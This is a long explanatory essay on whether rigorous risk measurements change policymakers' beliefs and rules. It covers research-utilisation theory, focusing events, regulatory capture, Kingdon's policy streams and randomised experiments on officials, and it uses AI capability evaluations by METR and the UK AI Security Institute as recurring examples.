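# Do rigorous quantitative risk measurements change policymakers' minds?

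## What it means for a measurement to change a policymaker's mind

Governments regulate medicines, air pollution, food and, more recently, artificial intelligence partly by using estimates of how many people a hazard harms or how likely a disaster is. Researchers give these estimates to policymakers, meaning elected or appointed officials, and members of their staff, who can propose, adopt or block a public rule. Political scientists have long studied what policymakers do with such research, under the name "research utilisation". The central question is whether precise measurements of a risk lead policymakers to change their beliefs and then act, or whether vivid events, organised interests and prior commitments mostly determine what they believe and do.

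Whether risk measurements change policymakers' minds matters to anyone who funds the measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes its work as research "to enable advanced AI governance" and hopes to shape policymaking worldwide. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of such bodies, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Yet AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It therefore has to work mostly by persuasion. If officials tend to ignore careful measurements, AISI's funders might get more for their money from publicity or lobbying. But if officials do respond to them,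 a wrong number can lead to a rule that harms companies and citizens.

### Measurements, cases and evaluations

A risk measurement is a quantified estimate of how likely or how large a harm is, which researchers reach by a stated method that others can check. One example is the estimate that almost a quarter of 5- to 16-year-olds in the Australian state of New South Wales were overweight or obese in 2004, a figure that Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) quote in *Does citation matter?*

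A vivid case is a single concrete event, victim or demonstration that illustrates a risk without measuring its size. In November 2026, for example, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That attack alone doesn't show how common such attacks are.

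Most estimates come with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that is narrower when the estimate is more precise. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how capable AI models are, enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228. For one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

METR's tests are capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, such as attack a simulated computer network. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is roughly to time skilled contractors on a set of mostly software tasks and have AI agents try the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

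*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations from studies of how AI systems affect people after deployment. A model that can break into a simulated network may not increase the number of real break-ins, because that also depends on who has access to the model and how good the defences are. An official who wants a risk measurement but receives a capability evaluation has to estimate these other factors, usually by judgement.

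### The chain from measurement to rule

Five things have to happen for a measurement to lead to a new rule. The finding has to reach the official, who has to understand it, believe it, and come to prefer a different policy because of it. That policy then has to survive bargaining, lobbying and the courts. Belief updating, the change in what someone thinks is true or likely after receiving new information, is complete by the third step, before most of the politics begins.

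Measurements don't easily reach policymakers. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, the Harvard sociologist Carol Weiss said that most policymakers are busy and put reading reports low on their list. She described how findings reach them anyway, through staff, expert commissions, the press and interest groups. Legislators, she said, often trust interest groups more than academics because they know what a lobbyist wants. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI policy to US federal regulators, reports that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supply more research citations than other commenters do.

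Policymakers can misunderstand a measurement by missing a small point. METR estimated that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long, but a legislator could easily read it as how long the model can work alone. The success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third of them, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

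An official who would rather not believe a figure like this has some legitimate reasons to doubt it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR (2026) also estimated that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions.

A policymaker who accepts a risk measurement may still oppose a rule based on it. Weiss listed what policymakers have to weigh that studies seldom cover: what a remedy would cost, how hard it would be to carry out, which groups would fight it, and what constituents would think. Following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, Weiss also argued that a community of contending parties settles most policy, and that one person in firm control rarely does.

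Some invented numbers help here. Suppose each step succeeds 70% of the time, given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance that a finding ends in a rule is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Now start from an official who has already read and understood the finding. Belief changes 70% of the time, while a rule follows in only 34% of cases (0.7³). So belief can change often and policy seldom, without anyone acting in bad faith. Better measurement also runs into a ceiling. Even if the finding reached every official, and every one of them understood and believed it, a rule would follow only 49% of the time (0.7²).

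Persistence, however, matters a lot. If each attempt has a 17% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because the same opponents tend to turn up each time, but campaigners do present the same finding repeatedly for years.

Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) collected data on a similar chain for *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*. They asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities what had happened to their research from the previous five years, and received 1,229 usable replies. They counted a scholar as passing a step if the scholar said it happened at least sometimes.

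| Step, as the scholar reported it | Scholars who passed | Share of those still on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Sent results to practitioners and professionals | 868 | 71% |
| They read and understood the reports | 800 | 92% |
| They cited the work in their own reports | 630 | 79% |
| They made efforts to adopt the results | 534 | 85% |
| The results influenced their decisions | 460 | 86% |
| The results led to applications | 412 | 90% |

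A third of the scholars reached the top step, about double the invented 17%. That figure is probably generous, because the researchers were grading their own influence, "sometimes" over five years is a low bar, and many practitioners can act without asking a legislature. Users' receptiveness, as the researchers estimated it, predicted success at every step except the last. Quantitative and qualitative work each had a slight advantage in getting sent to users at all, but neither made a detectable difference after that. This is survey evidence about social science in general, not about risk measurements, but it gives little support to the idea that numbers persuade simply because they are numbers.

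### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Weiss thought that few real cases fit the chain, in which research either influences a decision or loses its influence before reaching one. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, separated seven senses of "using" research. Scholars now mostly work with three, which *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces to Weiss and to later work by Pelz.

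In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a particular decision. In conceptual use, findings slowly change how officials understand a problem; Weiss called this "enlightenment". In symbolic use, officials cite evidence to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a disease is estimated to kill 5,000 children a year in some country. If the health ministry buys a vaccine it would not have bought without the estimate, the use is instrumental. If the estimate gradually leads officials who had thought of the disease as a nuisance to see it as a serious killer, and years later that view affects how they divide the budget, the use is conceptual. If the minister promised the vaccine before the election and the press office later found the estimate for the announcement, the use is symbolic. *How are mathematical models and results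 from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used by global health organisations* applies these same categories to real estimates of disease burden. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* adds "imposed" use, where officials consult research because their organisation requires it.

Only instrumental use matches the chain, and Weiss thought it needed an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Identifiable people have to be in charge of a well-defined decision, on an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings have to be clear and strong, reach those people while they are wrestling with the issue, and not conflict with powerful political interests. She allowed that some studies directly affect decisions, but usually narrow, low-level ones. She wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient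 themselves to problems". Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes this line and warns that conceptual use is probably more common and much harder to observe.

The mix of uses seems to depend on the institution. Class notes from a talk by Weiss, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, record her view that politicians most commonly use research to support a position they already hold, and that enlightenment is much rarer in legislatures than in the bureaucracy. In the public health agencies studied in *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy*, staff who used research did so mainly conceptually, and more often instrumentally than symbolically. According to the study, earlier work had found symbolic use more common than instrumental use.

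Symbolic use can still have an effect. Weiss pointed out that advocates can use evidence to strengthen their allies' resolve, win over the undecided and occasionally sway an opponent. A senator who quotes a figure for show may change a colleague's vote even though the figure did not change her own mind.

### Why citation does not prove influence

Counting citations in policy documents is the easiest way to look for influence, but a citation can show that research is relevant without showing that it had influence. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) holds that these citations can offer "direct evidence of the relevance" of research to policymaking. They are fairly scarce. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), which uses Overton, a large database of policy documents, finds that about 3.9% of scientific publications have at least one.

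Newson and colleagues examined whether citations of research showed that it had influenced childhood obesity policy in New South Wales. They gathered 86 government documents from 2000 to 2015, of which 47% cited obesity research, and read each citation in context. Some citations showed clear influence. For example, the plan for a children's health programme called Go4Fun said that officials had adapted it from an existing evidence-based programme, and cited the research. The same plan also cited a 1988 study on the value of involving parents, but there Newson and colleagues could tell only that the study supported the argument, not whether it had shaped anyone's thinking. A citation count would also miss some uses of research, because one government document gave the figure of almost a quarter of children without citing a source.

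A measurement changed a rule only if the rule would have been different without it. A citation can't show this, because nobody observes what would have happened without the measurement. Newson, King and colleagues (2018), in *Looking both ways*, reviewed 144 studies of how health research affects policy and found this problem throughout the field. Where an investigator starts also affects the answer. Investigators who trace a piece of research forward struggle to separate its effect from everything else going on at the time. Working back from a policy makes the other causes easier to see, but often investigators still cannot pick out any one study's contribution.

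Random assignment comes closest to supplying the comparison. Researchers give a finding to randomly chosen officials, withhold it from others, and attribute to the finding any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce. This works well for studying beliefs but is much less practical for studying rules, because hardly any researchers can randomly choose which legislatures receive a measurement and then wait ten years.

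The order of events is relatively easy to check, and a finding that arrives after a minister has announced a decision did not cause it. A finding that arrives earlier might have, particularly if the minister held the opposite view until then, but so might many other things that happened before the decision.

Another approach is to compare places that had the same evidence and chose differently. DARE was a programme in which American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues note in *US state government and DARE* that it stayed popular locally while evaluations repeatedly cast doubt on its lasting effect on drug use. According to the notes of Weiss's talk, her team interviewed decision-makers in four school districts in each of four states, all of which had run randomised evaluations with the same discouraging result. Some districts kept the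 programme because they valued the contact between children and police. Others cut it back or dropped it about eight years after the first evidence came in, partly because teenage drug use no longer felt like a crisis. This is a case of programme evaluation, not risk measurement, but it suggests that the evidence had some influence on the districts' decisions without settling them.

Officials' private records can reveal more about motive than any of this. Cabinet papers, internal messages and later testimony may show what people were reading and worrying about before they settled on a position. They are also the hardest to get. Newson and colleagues did not seek ministerial and cabinet briefings, because secrecy law probably covered them. Testimony also needs some caution, because officials gain by appearing to study the facts, as Weiss noted, and so have a reason to remember having done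 so.

Burnham's appearance before the committee on 30 November 2026 illustrates how hard it is to infer from public material what influenced a policymaker. He called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On the same day, his office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. The Straits Times reported the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations", alongside the cyberattack of the week before. The institute's work may have prompted the prime minister's words, but the attack could as easily have done so, or he may have already settled on the speech and his staff wanted a letter to go with it. The one-day gap between letter and speech does not distinguish these possibilities. Early drafts of the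 speech might, and so would the request for the letter, if there was one.

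## Four views of what moves policy

The competing explanations of Burnham's speech reflect three general views of what moves policy: measurements, vivid events, or interests and prior commitments. A fourth view is that measurements and events play different roles. On that view, the attack may have prompted Burnham to speak in November, while the institute's earlier testing informed what he said. Supporters developed all four views by studying other risks, from toxic waste to genocide.

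### Measurement persuades

Advocates of evidence-based policy, a movement that took much of its inspiration from clinical trials, think officials often choose badly because they are misinformed. A legislator votes on hundreds of subjects and knows few of them well. Her idea of how many people a hazard kills may come from a headline and be wrong by a factor of ten. If she already wants to save lives and is only mistaken about which hazards kill the most people, a credible estimate could change her vote. The US Congress wrote some of this thinking into the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which became law in January 2019 and requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence for their decisions.

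Statisticians can say how far a reasonable person should move. Under Bayes' rule, and with some simplifying assumptions, she takes a weighted average of her old belief and the new estimate. The weight on the estimate is

w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the typical error she expects in her own guess and e is the typical error of the measurement. Suppose she thinks a hazard kills 1,000 people a year, expects to be off by about 1,000, and then hears an estimate of 5,000. If the estimate is as rough as her guess, w is one half and she moves to 3,000. If researchers halve their error to 500, she moves to 4,200. If they halve it again, she moves to about 4,760. Precision is worth most when the measurement is still rough, and after that it changes her mind less and less.

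This view predicts that officials who see a risk estimate will move towards it, and will move further when it is more precise, whatever their party. Over time, governments should also spend more on the hazards that turn out to be largest. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) cites estimates that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year and poor diet and inactivity another 300,000. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up abandoned waste sites, which one analysis quoted in the paper considered an almost negligible health risk compared with more basic ones. Someone who believes in measurement would see this mismatch between spending and risk as a mistake that better information could correct. A difficulty for this view is that the tobacco deaths were already public knowledge.

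### Vivid events decide

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his full definition, which also requires that the event be rare, that its harm fall on a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to manage the news before the public hears it.

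Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress overcame a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract much attention but seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, cite research suggesting that a single event usually doesn't create an opportunity for change, and that experience has to build up over several events.

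*If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an essay by the psychologist Paul Slovic on why governments ignore genocide, suggests why a disaster might change policy when statistics don't. Slovic argues that people act on information about suffering only if it arouses feeling, and that large numbers arouse very little. In Rwanda in 1994, American defence intelligence had satellite photographs of massacre sites two days into the killing, so ignorance does not explain the government's inaction.

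Slovic starts from experiments on the senses. The perceived strength of a light or sound tends to grow as a power of its physical strength, with an exponent below one. In some studies of brightness the exponent is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths followed the same curve, 10,000 deaths would feel only ten times as bad as 100.

Slovic and colleagues looked for this numbing by asking people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to respond more to the share of lives saved than to the number. In another study, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Slovic also suspects, partly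 from experiments on donations to single victims, that compassion is greatest for one person and starts to fall at two. None of these people were officials deciding on a rule, but Slovic describes a government that reacted in much the same way. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the government had millions of cattle slaughtered, then changed its policy after a newspaper printed a photograph of a 12-day-old calf named Phoenix.

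Kuran and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, use the term "availability cascade" for the way alarm spreads from a few people to a whole country. In their account, it begins with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who know little about a hazard then copy what others seem to believe, while people who have doubts keep quiet because doubting looks callous. Each expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and the next expression more likely. Activists, companies or politicians who understand the process can start a cascade on purpose.

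One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, extrapolated from an unfinished rodent study to estimate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had banned them. The manufacturer agreed that year to stop selling Alar in the United States. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000.

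Kuran and Sunstein think the scare was unjustified, though they note a newspaper article by David Rall and Philip Landrigan that defended the science. The case suggests that a frightening figure with a picture attached can have more influence than a more careful figure that comes later. It doesn't show that officials and the public ignore figures, since the scare itself began with an estimate about 60 times higher than the EPA's eventual one.

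If Kuran and Sunstein are right about another of their cases, policy can change without the belief step of the chain. TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of a bomb or missile spread. According to Kuran and Sunstein, there are signs that the responsible officials did not believe in a terrorist attack but thought it would seem heartless to deny one. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after its creation. President Clinton approved most of them within a month, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year.

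If this view is right, regulation will follow memorable events, whatever the measured size of the risk. Two countries with the same statistics will regulate differently if different disasters come to mind, and Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that availability helps explain such differences. However, Kuran and Sunstein say they chose case studies that illustrate their theory well, so the cases can't show how often cascades drive regulation. They also grant that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to problems that governments have neglected for years.

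### Interests and prior commitments decide

Many scholars doubt that numbers or disasters matter much to officials who have reasons not to act. Some of these reasons are psychological. In motivated reasoning, people who dislike a conclusion look harder for flaws in the evidence for it, often without realizing they are doing so. An official who distrusts regulation may ask for a second study of a pollutant but accept the first study of what a ban would cost.

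Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, apply a similar idea to risk, in reply to Sunstein. They use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to take a risk seriously or dismiss it according to their view of how society should be organised. If they are right, disputes about the danger of guns or pollution are partly about whose way of life the law will endorse, and a better estimate of the danger won't settle them. Slovic evidently sees no conflict between this and his work on numbing. People may be numb to large numbers in general and still disagree about which dangers are real.

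The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. A rule that would cost one company $10 million and save ten million people $2 each is worth twice what it costs, but the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will write a letter to save $2. Officials who hear mainly from the company may come to share its outlook, even without bribery. The economists Viscusi and Gayer add that behavioural and political biases also affect government policies, so regulators may make their own errors when they try to correct the public's.

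Industry can also challenge the evidence itself. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of politically connected American physicists challenged the science on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Much of the method came from the tobacco industry's campaign. It involved keeping the safety of a product looking like an open question, so that officials could justify waiting for more research. This didn't require proving that the product was safe.

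The official from the earlier example shows why this can work even on someone reasonable. A measurement with a typical error of 250 had raised her estimate from 1,000 deaths to about 4,760. Now suppose a lobbyist, without offering a rival estimate, persuades her that the researchers' method may be biased, typically by 1,500 deaths in either direction. The weight she puts on the researchers' estimate falls from 94% to 30%, and her own estimate rises only to about 2,200. A larger sample would not help much, because her doubt is now about the method.

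People who hold this view expect officials' responses to depend on who would pay for a rule and whether the finding is welcome, and they expect each side to accept the numbers that suit it. The view explains well how governments can go decades without acting on a strong finding, but it explains Alar less well. An environmental group and a television programme defeated the manufacturer and the apple growers, who lost at least $125 million in six months in Washington State alone. The environmental group was also an organised interest, but if whoever wins counts as the stronger interest, no outcome could count against the view. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure each side's strength before the fight.

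### Measurement works indirectly

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how research and events might both matter in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the field's shift from linear models, in which one stage follows another, to Kingdon's "multiple streams". Kingdon drew on an earlier theory of organisations as "garbage cans", whose founders wrote that an organisation contains "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer" (quoted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* course notes).

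Kingdon distinguished three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups work on proposals, often for years and before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams.

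Measurements can enter this process in two places. They can serve as indicators, the statistics that reveal a problem or track its growth, but Kingdon thought that indicators usually needed "a little push" from a crisis, a symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Researchers can also use measurements to work out which proposals are sound while nobody is paying attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention shifts quickly but proposals develop slowly, because specialists have to revise an idea and get used to it, a process Kingdon called "softening". Most windows close before anyone uses them, so a researcher who starts work on the day of a disaster will probably finish too late. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists some of the reasons windows close, such as the crisis passing, a key person leaving, or no single proposal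 emerging.

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example, Love Canal, fits Kingdon's account at least as well as their own. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in New York State beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs led residents in starting a campaign that put the site on national television. Early in 1980 the state governor appointed an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious harm to health. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the panel had no appreciable influence on what followed. By contrast, a flawed study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents made the front page of the *New York Times* in May. That month President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and later in the year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up such sites.

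Yet the EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on abandoned waste before the 1978 publicity began. Kuran and Sunstein treat the publicity as crucial to the law's passage in 1980, and it probably was. But evidence may have influenced the law's contents, if the EPA based its early drafts on measured risks and not just on a hunch. A historian would need to examine those drafts, as well as the events of 1980, to find out.

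Measurements that change quickly may draw policymakers' attention without a separate disaster. DeLeo and colleagues argue that there is no sharp line between indicators and focusing events. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, cases rose so quickly that the count itself dominated the agenda, much as a disaster would. A risk that grows by 2% a year is unlikely to have this effect.

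The historian Theodore Porter proposed another indirect route in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit analysis of dams and other water projects under pressure from powerful opponents. An engineer who says that a dam's benefits exceed its costs is harder to accuse of favouritism than one who says that the dam seems like a good idea. This resembles the symbolic use of evidence, but the effect can last longer, because an agency that has defended ten projects with a formula can't easily drop it when the eleventh fails the test. The agency may then have to give up a project that its own staff still want. Porter's account implies that agencies under attack will quantify more than officials whose judgement everyone respects.

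Kingdon's theory is hard to test because it can explain nearly any law after the fact by saying that the streams must have joined. Its predictions about what laws contain are easier to test. If Kingdon is right, laws that follow a disaster should resemble proposals that existed before it, and governments without a proposal ready should mostly make gestures. DeLeo and colleagues do report that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, without closely examining whether those programmes work.

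### Where the views part

The clearest disagreement is about whether officials change their minds in response to numbers. People who believe that measurement persuades expect officials to move towards a credible estimate even when it is unwelcome. Those who stress interests and prior commitments expect much less movement in that case, or none. Kingdon's followers could accept either result, since an official who privately accepts a finding may have no chance to use it for years. Randomised experiments on officials can directly test whether they change their minds.

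Slovic's theory implies that a story about one victim should have more influence than a statistic about thousands. This is less obvious for legislators, who have staff to check claims, hear sad stories every week, and have to defend their votes. Experiments on donors can't show how legislators respond, and party loyalty might outweigh the effects of both stories and statistics.

It is harder to tell whether policymakers act because of a measurement or because of an event. If measurements persuade them, a large and well-measured toll should eventually lead to a rule even without a disaster. If vivid events drive their decisions, that toll should not be enough, and a small but memorable risk should lead to a rule. In Kingdon's account, the event mostly explains when a law passes, and earlier research explains what is in it. Testing this account requires checking when each clause was first drafted,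 as well as what was in the news before the vote.

The views also differ on whether anyone needs persuading when the danger arrives. Slovic thinks people can't rely on their feelings about mass killing, and wants laws and institutions that compel a response. Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants from public alarm, with peer review and cost-benefit analysis to guide them. A threshold rule relies even less on persuasion. It requires or permits action once a measured quantity passes a set value, so in principle officials could follow it even if the number didn't change their minds.

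Governments still have to adopt such a rule and then obey it. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States took 40 years to ratify it. Senator William Proxmire made 3,211 speeches in favour of ratification over 19 years. According to Slovic, ratification finally came because President Reagan wanted to atone for an embarrassing visit to a German cemetery where SS officers were buried. The first occasion to use the law was Iraq's destruction of its rural Kurdish population, and the Reagan administration sided with Saddam Hussein.

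## Do officials change their beliefs when shown a number?

In most randomised experiments on officials, the average participant's beliefs shift part of the way towards a research finding they are shown. Researchers have run these experiments on Brazilian mayors, American school administrators, aid workers and state treasury staff, among others. Few experiments follow officials long enough to find out whether a policy changes, and nearly all concern how well a programme works rather than how large a risk is.

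### Brazilian mayors

Mayors in Brazil have a lot of control over local schools and taxes, so a mayor who changes her mind can often change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities at conventions of a national association of local governments.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for very young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then bid for the result of a real study, knowing only where it took place and how many children took part. Each official had 100 lottery tickets to bid with, and the lottery prize was a trip to the United States. Almost everyone bid something, and the average bid was 45 tickets, worth perhaps $36. Officials bid about 9% more for large studies than for small ones.

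Most participants received the result regardless of their bid, so Hjort and colleagues could also observe officials who were less eager to see it. On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their old belief and one-third to the study. For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read that it was 0.1 would move to about 0.3. For scale, an extra year of Brazilian high school adds about 0.2.

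About 28% of officials did not change their beliefs at all, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Part of this variation is probably an artefact, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, which hid some small changes and exaggerated others. Hjort and colleagues also tested for confirmation bias, by which people accept evidence more readily when it agrees with what they already think. They found no sign of this, but note in *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions* that early childhood programmes are not a highly charged topic in Brazil.

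The second experiment tested whether research changed policy. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. The 38% who came heard a 30-minute lecture on studies of such letters, asked questions for another 15 minutes, and took home a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities. About 32% of those in the control group were sending reminders. An invitation raised the figure by about 4 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the mayors who attended, attending raised it by

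4 / 0.38 ≈ 10 percentage points.

The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials reported nearly the same increase as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just saying what interviewers wanted to hear. Well over a year after the lecture, beliefs about the letters' effect were also about 20% closer to the figure it presented.

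This is probably the best evidence that showing research to officials can change what a government does, but the policy was easy to accept. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose one that was cheap, simple and not obviously sensitive. The letters bring in money, which every mayor wants, and late taxpayers have no organized group to object on their behalf. A third of municipalities already sent reminders, so the idea was familiar. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any figures would have worked just as well.

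Even so, most invited mayors did not attend the lecture. If those who did were otherwise like the control group, about a third of them would have sent reminders anyway, and the lecture led only about one in seven of the rest to send them.

### Confidence intervals and good news

Suppose an official thinks a chemical kills 200 people a year and is 95% sure the true number is between 100 and 300. She reads a study that puts the number at 400. Bayes' rule again gives the weight she should put on the study, using half the width of each range in place of the typical error. Her own range has a half-width of 100. If the study's interval is 350 to 450, its half-width is 50 and the weight is 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8. If the interval is 100 to 700, its half-width is 300 and the weight is only 0.1. Someone who ignores the interval would give the study the same weight in either case, say 0.5.

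| Study's estimate | Study's interval | Correct weight | Correct new belief | New belief if she ignores the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 350 to 450 | 0.8 | 360 | 300 |
| 400 | 100 to 700 | 0.1 | 220 | 300 |

Suppose a ban is worth its cost if the chemical kills more than 250 people a year. After the precise study, she should support a ban, and she will even if she ignores the interval. After the rough study, she should still oppose a ban, but she will support one if she ignores the interval. Ignoring it also makes her overconfident. Her range after the rough study should be about 125 to 315 deaths a year, but if she treats that study as being as precise as her own belief, her range narrows to about 230 to 370. She will then respond too little to the next study, even if it is a good one.

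Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for this mistake among 400 people recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers in government, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, and spread probabilities over a range of answers to show how sure they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them invented results that included a figure two percentage points above or below their estimate, with narrow intervals, wide intervals or none, all chosen at random.

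Participants updated more on good news than on bad news. When the results were better than they expected, the odds that they gave the results more weight than their old belief were about twice as high. The size of this bias is uncertain. When Vivalt and Coville excluded only the most extreme answers, the average weight on the new results was 17 percentage points higher for good news. The difference fell to 8 points, and could have been due to chance, when they excluded more answers. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials.

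Vivalt and Coville also conclude that people respond too little to the width of the interval. This result is noisier and was statistically significant in only one of their three tests. In a separate task, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one participant's choice would be carried out. Wide intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by about 8 percentage points, so participants did not ignore the width entirely.

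The Brazilian experiment supports the idea that officials notice precision but don't respond to it enough. Hjort and colleagues used a Colombian study with about 11 times as many children as a Jamaican one. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight, relative to their own beliefs, as the Jamaican one. They gave it only 1.8 times as much.

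These mistakes can build up. Vivalt and Coville simulated a person with typical biases reading six studies of a cash transfer programme. That person would end up believing the programme raises enrolment by 4.5 points, when the correct belief is 4.1, and their 95% range would be about 31% too narrow. Policymakers in their sample began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing the programmes less well. But Vivalt and Coville did not find that policymakers updated with more bias than researchers.

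Part of the trouble may be that confidence intervals are hard to read. In Vivalt and Coville's follow-up with 877 online workers, people bid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although both contain the same information. They came closer to the Bayesian answer when they were given the sample size. If officials are similar, researchers should probably state the sample size next to the interval. This would help less with AI capability evaluations, where much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks rather than the number of attempts.

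It is unclear how the good-news bias affects officials' responses to risk estimates, because a high estimate of a hazard is bad news, unlike a high estimate of a programme's benefit. If officials discount disappointing numbers in general, they will respond too weakly on learning that a hazard is worse than they thought. If they are only optimistic about programmes, the bias may not extend to hazards.

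### Politically contested policies

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) asked local and state policymakers across the United States to accept something that their party disliked, which neither Brazilian experiment did. Lee told a random group that experts from several universities had studied an issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat (the policy at issue was a ban), or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. He later gave the same information to the officials who hadn't yet seen it.

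Officials moved towards the experts' position in both designs, and according to Political Science Now's *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?*, they did so even when it went against their party's usual view. This is evidence against the view that prior commitments decide everything. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) found that Lee's published results could be reproduced almost perfectly with his own code. That makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, though it doesn't show that a new group of officials would react the same way.

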